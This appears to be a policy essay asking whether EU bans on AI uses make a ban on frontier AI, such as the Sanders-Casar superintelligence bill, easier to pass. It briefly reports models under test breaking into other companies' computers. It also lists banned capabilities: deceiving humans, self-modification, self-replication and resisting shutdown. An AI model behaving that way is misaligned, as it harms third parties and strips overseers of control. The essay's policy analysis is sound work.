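# Bans on AI uses and bans on frontier AI capabilities: do their political differences stop one from easing the other?

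## The two kinds of ban and the claim that one eases the other

A legislature can place two kinds of ban on artificial intelligence (AI). A use ban forbids people to apply AI to a given purpose, such as rating citizens on their social behaviour, however simple or advanced the software is. A frontier capability ban forbids anyone to build AI systems above a stated level of ability, whatever they intend to do with them. Its name comes from "frontier models", the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. The European Union has applied use bans since February 2025. Frontier capability bans are still proposals, among them a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026.

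Some people who want to ban frontier AI capabilities hope that bans on AI uses will make such a ban easier to win. Sceptics answer that the two kinds of ban face different opponents, have very different costs and respond to different kinds of harm, so winning one does little to help win the other.

The two bans also bind mostly different organisations. A use ban falls mainly on deployers, such as the employers, police forces, schools and shops that put an AI system to work, while a frontier capability ban falls on developers, the organisations that train the models. Lighter measures, such as requiring a company to publish its safety plans or let officials test its model, are not bans, because the company may still build the model. The Senate bill S. 2938 of 2025, whose text congress.wiki reproduces, is one of these lighter measures. It would set up a federal testing programme for advanced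 AI and have the programme's staff give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI into four tiers of risk. Article 5 deals with the top tier, "unacceptable risk", and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* it is the first law anywhere to draw such lines. In its original form it prohibits eight practices:

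- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and do them significant harm;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people on their conduct or character where the rating leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
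- scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people at a distance and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for certain serious cases.

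The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A year after the first prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum could find no announced enforcement action under any of them, and responsibility for enforcing them was divided among many national bodies. Ireland's draft law alone divides the work among its central bank, workplace tribunal, media regulator and data protection authority.

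The most important point for the comparison is that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than the technology behind them. An employer may not use a camera and a neural network to read its staff's emotions, but a company may own, improve and sell the same network for a lawful purpose. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military or national-security purposes. A developer could therefore train a model of any size and ability without violating Article 5.

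The two kinds of ban are not entirely separate. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that the prohibitions also apply to general-purpose systems, and that a provider must not put on the market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. The Commission also counted "in-house development" as putting a system into service, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for research. A use ban can therefore require some work from developers, but it does not limit the capabilities of the systems they may build.

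### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most fields. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill contains a temporary prohibition and a permanent one, which work differently.

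The temporary ban is a pause on "advanced" AI, defined by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold as 10^25 operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The bill sets no date for this, so the pause would continue if Congress left the department half-funded. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold for a much milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which gives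 its developer duties to assess and report.

After the pause, developers would work under something like a licensing system. They would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet, modified, or disabled.

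The permanent prohibition covers artificial superintelligence itself, defined by what a system can do. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or one capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a much lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning. A model that fits that description would be close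 to what the earlier wording would have outlawed.

A developer can calculate before training begins whether a planned model will cross a compute threshold, but nobody can calculate in advance whether it "exceeds human cognitive performance". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities had become too much. The bill deals with part of this difficulty by also banning "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these includes a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Laboratories can test for these capacities, at least roughly, and some are less remote than superintelligence.

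The bill's penalties are heavier than the fines for violating Article 5. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and individuals outside any company who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be excluded from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution, with the loss of the company's charter.

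The bill went to one committee in each chamber and has not come out of either. An Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, asking for "a more measured approach". Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce this one when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Gioino (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he will have a Senate majority behind him by then. But a majority for the Democrats, with whom Sanders votes, would still leave the ban some way short of a majority. President Trump could also veto it, and his Executive Order 14409 already rules out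 mandatory licensing of new models, a far weaker measure than a ban.

The idea predates the bill. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign it. The Statement has no threshold, agency or penalties, and its prohibition is conditional, whereas the bill's is permanent.

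As of December 2026, no country or American state appears to have enacted a frontier capability ban. This limits what anyone can claim about the politics of such bans, since nobody has seen one pass, survive a change of government or collapse under lobbying. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. Bills show which legislators are willing to sponsor a ban, though a legislator risks little by sponsoring a bill that has no prospect of passing. Weaker duties on developers, such as testing and disclosure, have led to real contests with the same companies, but over much smaller stakes. Bans on other technologies have passed, and their aftermath is on record, but they involved different industries, rival states and harms.

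### The precedent claim and the three differences

Those who hope use bans will ease capability bans can argue that a legislature that has banned social scoring has already accepted that some AI should be kept off its market, without weighing costs and benefits case by case. It has also had to write definitions, appoint authorities and set penalties, and its members have voted for a ban and seen what followed at the next election. On this view, campaigners who later propose prohibiting superintelligence are asking to add one item to a list, which is a smaller request than the first prohibition. The term "red lines" encourages this view because it covers both prohibited uses and prohibited capabilities, as in the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025.

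Three differences weigh against this. First, those who lose from a use ban are many and scattered, and few of them depend on the banned practice, whereas a frontier capability ban hits the core business of a handful of rich and powerful developers. Second, the stakes are much higher for a capability ban. An employer that may not scan faces for signs of boredom loses a minor tool. Frontier developers are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the sponsors, and governments see military and national power at stake. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Third, supporters of use bans can point to people whom a system has already wronged, while Sanders warns of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, which has not happened and which many people doubt will happen, though his office also cites incidents in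 2026 in which models under test broke into other companies' computers.

The differences are independent, so a reader may accept one and reject another. For example, a developer could be powerful even though events have convinced the public of the danger. A harm could also be well documented while its remedy is too expensive for any government to accept.

### Feasibility as a matter of degree

Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a ban to be "politically feasible". *Understanding Political Feasibility* (2013), by the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, treats feasibility as a matter of degree, whereas in everyday talk a measure is either feasible or not. The paper rules out only what is strictly impossible, such as a proposal that breaks a law of nature. Otherwise, an outcome is more feasible the more probable it is, given that the people who could bring it about try. Hostile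 majorities, tight budgets and public indifference make an outcome less probable but not impossible, and all of them can change. For a ban, the relevant outcome is that a legislature enacts it and then keeps it, since a ban that the next government repeals has achieved little.

On this understanding, the precedent claim compares two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that a serious effort to win a frontier capability ban succeeds in a world where a use ban came first, and p₀ the chance in an otherwise identical world without the use ban. Carry-over means that p₁ is greater than p₀. If p₁ is smaller, the use ban has made the capability ban harder to win, perhaps because voters and legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. If the two are equal, the political differences between the bans have blocked any effect.

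Low odds of a superintelligence ban therefore don't by themselves refute carry-over. If a use ban raised the chance of a superintelligence ban from 2% to 3%, carry-over would have occurred even though the superintelligence ban remained very unlikely. Rising support for both bans doesn't prove carry-over either, because a single scandal may have frightened people into supporting both. To show carry-over, one has to show that the use ban itself made the superintelligence ban more likely.

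### Why a few large losers organise and many small ones do not

The first difference, between scattered deployers and a few developers, matters because of an argument the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest may fail to band together to pursue it. When a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each member has a reason to let others pay. Whether anyone pays depends on how the gain is divided. Let V be the value of success to the whole group, F the fraction that goes to one member, and C the cost of the campaign. That member will pay for the campaign alone, if necessary, whenever F × V is greater than C.

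Whether opponents of a ban lobby against it depends heavily on how many of them there are, as some invented figures show. Suppose that defeating a ban is worth 100 million dollars to an industry and that the campaign costs 10 million. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each stands to gain 20 million, so any one of them would profit even if it funded the campaign alone. If the same 100 million is spread over 50,000 employers, each stands to gain only 2,000 dollars. An equal share of the cost would be 200 dollars, but no single contribution of that size will decide the outcome, so each employer does better to keep the money and hope that others pay. As a result, only the five firms have a lobby, although the total at stake is the same in both cases.

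Olson allowed that, as an exception, large groups do organise when an association offers members something outsiders cannot have, such as insurance, training or legal advice. An association that exists for those reasons can also lobby. Employers and police forces already have such associations, so their opposition to a use ban may be weak because the ban matters little to them. If so, a lack of organisation explains less of that weakness than it seems to.

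The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the reasoning to the people who gain from a law as well as those who lose. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's perceived costs fall on few people or many, and whether its perceived benefits go to few or many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, and the public mostly looks on | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a public that has no organisation of its own (a ban on superintelligence) |
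| Costs spread over many | Client politics: a small group obtains a favour, and those who pay for it hardly notice | Majoritarian politics: no side has much reason to organise, and general opinion counts for more (a ban on emotion recognition at work) |

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work fits the bottom right-hand box fairly well. Millions of employees gain a little privacy, and many employers lose access to a tool that few of them had bought. The fit is imperfect because some firms make the software and could lose most of their European sales, but these firms are small compared with the employers' associations or the large technology companies. A police force that wants real-time face recognition would be harder to place, because it is organised and cares strongly about the tool.

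The Sanders-Casar ban belongs in the top right-hand box. Its costs would fall first on the few companies able to train frontier models. Its benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go to everyone alive and to people not yet born, who are unorganised. The costs may also reach investors and patients who might have had a better drug sooner, but their reasons to organise are as weak as the beneficiaries', and the developers can speak for them.

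Laws in that box do pass. Wilson argued that this happens because an "entrepreneur" takes up the cause of the unorganised and uses a scandal or crisis to put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader, who could point to deaths on the road, did this to the American car makers before Congress passed its vehicle safety law in 1966.

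## The case that the differences block any carry-over

In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating how people use AI from regulating the development of increasingly capable systems. Koonin, a former chief scientist of BP and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, considers regulating uses in hiring, lending, policing or medicine feasible and already under way. He thinks the usual methods mostly fail when applied to development. Car safety rules worked in the United States whether or not other countries adopted them, and he argues that limits on AI development lack this advantage. Treating use and development regulation as one project, he writes, "imports the apparent feasibility of use regulation to lend credibility to development regulation".

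Koonin's paper dates from June 2026, three months before Sanders announced his bill, and it deals with regulation in general. Its objections should apply at least as strongly to a ban, since a ban demands more of developers and governments than a testing rule does. But Koonin does not ask whether an earlier use ban would change the odds of a frontier capability ban. He objects that advocates borrow credibility they have not earned, so a case against carry-over needs a further argument that a use ban would not improve those odds.

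### Three obstacles to limits on development

A government that halts frontier training at home will want to know whether its rivals have halted too. Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have spread slowly partly because they are hard to hide. Enrichment plants and reactors show up on satellite images, tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air, and uranium passes through supply chains that inspectors can follow. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences, which synthesis companies can screen for, or the vaccinations a country might give its own people before an attack. In his view, AI leaves no such traces. A data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, researchers publish their methods, and anyone with a finished model can copy it in seconds.

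This matters politically because states may refuse an agreement if they cannot check that others are complying, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes. The same report finds, however, that many AI agreements could be verifiable. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is also a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), trained on rented cloud computers. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training text, so training this model on 15 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the 10^25 at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin to apply. Larger training runs need much more hardware, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could still track that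 hardware.

Even if inspectors could see everything, governments might not want a ban. Koonin expects states to honour agreements while complying is easy and to break them when it becomes burdensome. He cites the climate treaties, from which some countries withdrew while others revised their targets or kept emitting. AI adds a military motive because leading in it gives a country an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. He argues that democracies with open research would comply visibly while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional, so a ban would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. He concedes that sustained pressure from the United States and its allies slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Powerful states can therefore sometimes make restraint last, although in that case they were mostly restraining other countries.

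The remaining obstacle is domestic politics. Koonin thinks a country that gives up AI development would also give up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug discovery, which a country does not lose by giving up nuclear weapons. He expects oncologists, farmers, software developers and educators to oppose restraint, and he calls its politics "probably unsustainable". His argument is mainly about whether a ban would last. A frightened legislature might pass one, and a later legislature might repeal it after years of complaints from hospitals and industry.

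How much these groups would lose depends on the ban's design. The Sanders-Casar pause would let people keep using systems already on the market, so an oncologist would keep today's diagnostic tool and miss only the better version that might have followed. People usually fight harder to keep a tool they already have than to get one that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether public anger helps

Many Americans are angry about AI, but Koonin argues that supporters of a frontier ban should not count on this anger to overcome these obstacles, because it is overwhelmingly about use. In his view, people object to AI in hiring, policing, content moderation and the media, and to the energy it consumes, but not to the United States being at the frontier. He adds that anyone worried about bias and accountability should want American developers in the lead, because lawsuits, campaigns and elections can influence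 them but not their rivals in authoritarian states.

Koonin cites no survey for this description of the public mood, but others describe it similarly. Anton Leicht's essay *Seductive Salience* argues that politicians attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, such as jobs, child safety or hostility to large technology companies. The dangers that worry Leicht most, including biological misuse and models that act unpredictably, may never become prominent in this way. Leicht's earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that a mass movement for AI safety would have to recruit people through these other grievances and would then drift towards them.

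But people who are angry about other things can still come to support a frontier ban. Leicht's own example is Sanders, who came to the idea of an AI pause from a long fight against corporate power. Anger about energy use also affects frontier development directly, because data centres train models as well as run them. A town that refuses to host one may therefore obstruct frontier development, whatever its residents think about superintelligence.

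In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws after a mixed coalition opposed it, including artists in Nashville and people who fear human extinction. Leicht thinks such coalitions are good at blocking proposals but struggle to agree on alternatives. If so, this victory is weak evidence that one could pass a frontier ban, which requires a majority to agree on a text.

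### The argument in premises

Restated for bans, the argument runs as follows:

1. A government can enforce a use ban within its own territory and gain most of the benefit, whatever other countries do.
2. A frontier capability ban gives little protection unless developers abroad stop as well, and no government can reliably check that they have.
3. A country that stops while its rivals continue loses military and economic strength, so governments have good reason to refuse a ban or evade it.
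4. A frontier capability ban withholds benefits that many voters and professions want, so a government that enacted one would face growing pressure to repeal it.
5. Public anger about AI does not offset these pressures, because it is aimed at uses.
6. A legislature is therefore much less likely to enact and keep a frontier capability ban than a use ban.
7. Conclusion: an earlier use ban does not make a frontier capability ban any more likely.

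The premises about verification and rival states affect feasibility only if legislators believe them, because legislatures sometimes pass laws that don't work. Koonin tends to treat the claim that restraint would fail or backfire together with the claim that governments would not sustain it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates them. It argues that the world will probably never establish an effective global pause, and that such a pause would do more harm than good because the institutions enforcing it could become a permanent tyranny. Only the first claim is about feasibility, so someone could reject the second and still think a ban has no chance.

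### Rich developers or many beneficiaries

Many people who doubt carry-over would replace the premise about widespread benefits with a simpler one, that a few rich developers will block the ban because it would destroy their main business. This is Olson's reasoning about concentrated interests. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman used a related theory to explain how industries obtain laws they want, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to the large technology companies. Blocking an unwelcome law takes similar resources and is often easier, since a bill can die in committee.

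The two versions give different reasons why a use ban would not help pass a frontier ban. If developers are the obstacle, the use ban didn't help because its campaign overcame only some indifferent employers and a few small software vendors, leaving the developers' lobbyists as strong as before. If Koonin is right, it didn't help because it took nothing away from oncologists or farmers, who would have no reason to object until a frontier ban came up.

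The versions also differ over how many developers there are. Koonin describes frontier development as the work of "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions", but he also mentions its concentration in "a small number of private companies". Both can be true if many countries build capable AI while only a few companies build the most capable. A frontier ban would then apply only to those companies, and the difficulty of reaching hundreds of institutions would matter less, at least until others caught up. Barnett names the United States and China as the primary actors and thinks an agreement could be built around them.

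Evidence for one version can therefore count against the other. If a few developers paid for nearly all the lobbying against a ban while medical and farming associations stayed silent, this would support the claim that developers are the obstacle. It would also weaken Koonin's claim, because the beneficiaries would be less vocal than he says. Developers might also come to accept a ban because it bound their competitors too. If they had been the main obstacle, the ban should then be much easier to pass, but on Koonin's account hospitals, farmers and rival states would still stand in the way.

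Both obstacles may be real. Barnett lists them separately among the things that could take away governments' option of restraining AI. He rates company influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and he expects company influence to make the dependence worse. But a sceptic who relies on both obstacles has to say how much each one matters. Otherwise the argument will seem to be confirmed whether or not developers lobby heavily.

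Olson's theory also creates a problem for Koonin, who counts "every citizen" who might benefit from AI-assisted medicine among the eventual opponents of restraint. Such diffuse interests seldom organise. His argument therefore depends on Olson's exception for associations that already exist for other reasons, such as medical societies and farmers' unions, and on their members caring enough about future models to make the associations act.

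Some of those associations may want the opposite. The policy researcher Dean Ball wrote an earlier essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), in response to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Like Koonin, Ball separates rules on AI models from rules on what people do with them, and he expects politics to spoil the rules on models. But he expects the pressure to come from people who want AI held back.

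In Ball's imaginary example, a legislature sets up a state agency to prevent AI catastrophes, but the agency finds few to prevent. Parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. To prove its worth, the agency finds fault with developers' safety paperwork, and legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. Educators and doctors are the most powerful supporters of restraint in Ball's account, but they oppose it in Koonin's. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds lawyers, financial services and media companies to the list of supporters. He also says that frontier development is relatively visible to the law because so few firms do it, which is hard to reconcile with Koonin's account.

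Ball's essay therefore anticipates only part of Koonin's paper. It does not discuss bans, or whether one law makes another easier to pass. If the professions that fear AI outweigh those that profit from it, a frontier ban has more potential allies than Koonin allows. The agency in Ball's example starts with catastrophic risk and gradually expands into policing ordinary uses. An agency that started with uses might expand to models for the same reasons, which would be carry-over if it made a frontier ban more likely.

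### From "much harder" to "no effect"

The conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. The sixth step compares a frontier capability ban with a use ban, but carry-over depends on whether the chance of a frontier ban is higher after a use ban (p₁) than without one (p₀).

Some invented numbers show the gap. Suppose a lasting American ban requires Congress to pass it (a 10% chance), rival powers to then accept similar limits (20%), and later governments to keep it (25%). Then p₀ = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5%. If an earlier use ban raises the chance in Congress to 12% and changes nothing else, p₁ is 0.6%. All of Koonin's obstacles are as large as before and the ban is still very unlikely, but the use ban has increased its chances by a fifth.

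The gap in the argument would close if some obstacle were absolute, because one of the three chances would then be zero, and so would their product, however much the others improved. Koonin calls his constraints "hard", but philosophers who treat feasibility as Lawford-Smith does use that word only for constraints that make an outcome strictly impossible, and call the rest "soft". Some critics think the distinction is false, though Silva, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the account that uses it. By these philosophers' standard, distrust between states and the wishes of farmers are soft constraints. Koonin also treats his constraints as changeable, since he wants public money for research into how neural networks work, partly because it could make oversight easier.

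Leicht comes closer to describing an absolute obstacle when he calls the chances of earlier proposals by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez "basically nil either way". But he is estimating the chances, and they could still rise from near zero.

The blocking argument therefore works only if a use ban changes nothing that affects the prospects of a frontier capability ban. That has to be true of rival states and the people who benefit from AI, but also of legislators' habits, voters' expectations, and the definitions and expert staff that a use ban leaves behind. It is most plausible for rival states, since China's plans for superintelligence hardly depend on whether European employers may use AI to read workers' emotions from their faces.

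The premise is much less secure in domestic politics, and Koonin gives a reason to doubt it. If advocates can borrow credibility from use rules, as he complains, then those rules make limits on development look more credible to some people, possibly including the legislators who will vote on them. Those votes would count even if the credibility were undeserved. To keep his conclusion, Koonin would also have to argue that the effect fades before any vote, or that a ban passed because of it would not last.

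Koonin himself supports narrow international agreements against autonomous weapons that kill without real human oversight, against using AI to design chemical or biological weapons, and against using it to attack the systems that control nuclear forces. These are mostly bans on uses. Enforcing a ban on AI-assisted weapon design, however, would probably require officials to test which models can help with it, and the Sanders-Casar bill includes that same ability among its forbidden "precursor characteristics". Tests developed for the use ban would therefore also help enforce a capability ban. But the capability ban would still have the drawback that Koonin emphasises, because a model that can help design a toxin may also be able to help design a medicine.

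A sceptic could draw the weaker conclusion that a use ban helps too little to matter. Koonin's obstacles support this better, because when the other chances are small, even a large gain in Congress adds little to the overall chance. In the invented example, doubling the chance in Congress from 10% to 20% would raise the overall chance by only half a percentage point. Whether that is too little depends on the value of a capability ban, and a campaigner who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would think half a point worth a lot of work.

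## The case that use bans still help, and the case that frontier bans can do without them

Campaigners for limits on advanced AI disagree about whether use bans are a useful step towards a frontier capability ban. Some treat every ban on AI as helping to bring about the next one. Others have designed a frontier ban that works through computer chips and data centres and does not depend on use bans, such as those on social scoring.

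### Uses and behaviours on one list

The widest support for the first view comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and several former heads of state. The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

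An essay that accompanied the Call on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes red lines on uses, which bind the people who deploy or operate a system, from red lines on behaviours, which bind its design. Both can apply to the same subject, such as surveillance. A use red line would forbid a city from running its street-camera footage through AI, even though the software could do the job. A behavioural red line would require an AI assistant to refuse to track its owner's neighbours, even when the owner asks or someone tries to trick it.

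A behavioural red line falls short of a frontier capability ban, because a very powerful model could comply by reliably refusing to cross it. But the essay would require developers to prove in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will comply. It says the developers of today's large language models probably cannot do this, in which case they would have to redesign their systems. A government that applied this requirement strictly would keep the leading models off the market until someone found a way to prove them safe, although companies could still train them.

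Some of the Call's examples would restrict training. One would ban developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and another would ban developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately. Both are frontier capability bans, defined by what a system can do rather than by its training compute. The campaign offers them only as illustrations and leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Still, its list includes both social scoring and self-improving AI, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes the Call as covering what an AI system may be "built or used to do".

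### What the campaign expects to carry over

The OECD.AI essay cites existing rules as evidence that red lines are already taking shape. Its examples include Article 5 of the EU AI Act, laws and bills in Texas, New York and California, a Brazilian bill, and a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in 2021. It acknowledges that many of these efforts are voluntary and that few account for the risks of the most advanced systems. The binding prohibitions on the list mostly concern uses, while the entries on dangerous capabilities are mostly promises, such as the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 to define intolerable levels of risk.

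The essay concludes from this list that the world can "build on existing foundations" to reach an enforceable agreement, which would then prepare the way for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. The Call's website has a similar list in answer to the question "Are we starting from scratch?" and describes it as "principles and precedents" to build on. On this view, existing rules would supply legal models, agreed principles and some momentum.

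The campaign assumes that use bans make frontier bans easier to win, but neither text explains how a ban on social scoring would make a legislature more likely to ban superintelligence. The Call argues that red lines are feasible because rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and because they have already agreed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These arguments would be just as strong if nobody had ever banned an AI use.

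Randolph and Rotenberg, who run the American advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, come closer to an argument in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (2024). They call fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions" and try to show that bans are a normal part of American government. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration has banned powdered medical gloves. Randolph and Rotenberg think the government institutes that test advanced AI should be equally ready to forbid unsafe systems. The product bans give the precedent claim some support, but they involved minor products with known victims, so they offer little evidence about a ban on technology that governments consider vital.

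Randolph and Rotenberg also trace AI prohibitions to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, an early statement of principles that their organisation promotes. The Guidelines called for bans on secret profiling and social scoring, and for an obligation to shut down any system that humans no longer control. Eight years later, the EU has banned social scoring, but no government appears to have banned building systems that could escape control. Putting both demands in one document has not been enough to make them advance together.

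Differences in enforcement may help to explain this. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, had already distinguished uses from behaviours and described their governance as "somewhat distinct". A government would typically punish violations of a use red line after they happen. For behaviours, it may need design requirements, licences and certificates before a system reaches the market. Fining employers for scanning faces gives an authority experience of investigation and procedure, but does not teach it to judge whether a developer's proof of safety is sound.

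### The Athens Roundtable on political feasibility

The campaign's clearest claim about politics comes from a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law, which met in London on 4 December 2025. The session's 76 experts came from 16 countries and included staff of AI companies and national AI safety institutes. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international limits for the time being. They thought the most workable path was to align existing rules step by step. Governments could write red lines into purchasing contracts, financing terms and industry rules; lawyers could draft model laws for countries to adapt; and regulators could coordinate enforcement of data protection, consumer and competition law. Participants expected this to "gradually" make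 enforcing red lines more politically viable.

This is a claim that small measures make larger ones more feasible, which is the kind of effect carry-over requires. But it concerns enforcing red lines in general, and the report on the session gives no example of this happening. The participants spoke anonymously, and The Future Society, which summarised their views, is one of the two organisations behind the Call. The claim is best read as informed opinion from people who mostly want red lines to succeed.

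The obstacles the participants identified also varied greatly by subject. For manipulation and child safety, they expected difficulty proving that an AI system had caused a particular psychological injury, and they expected companies to lobby or threaten to withdraw their services. For loss of control, they considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite, and they predicted that governments would claim national-security exemptions to win a race. A model law on children's chatbots might help another country pass a similar law, but it is hard to see how it would bring the United States and China closer to an agreement on self-improving AI.

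For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several participants preferred to attach AI red lines to existing weapons treaties instead of negotiating new ones. That strategy relies on the precedent of earlier weapons bans, not of bans on AI uses.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its website also describes a more modest goal for that date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers from willing countries to launch them.

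The campaign had hoped the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document defining clear red lines. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* instead reported a general appeal from Secretary-General António Guterres and plans for a second Dialogue in May 2027. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

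Later that month 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission, endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they asked for mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause.

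On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he wanted it within a year, which would be almost a year after the Call's deadline. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Governments that had yet to begin these discussions in late November were not going to have an enforceable agreement by the deadline five weeks later, so the campaign was going to miss its main target.

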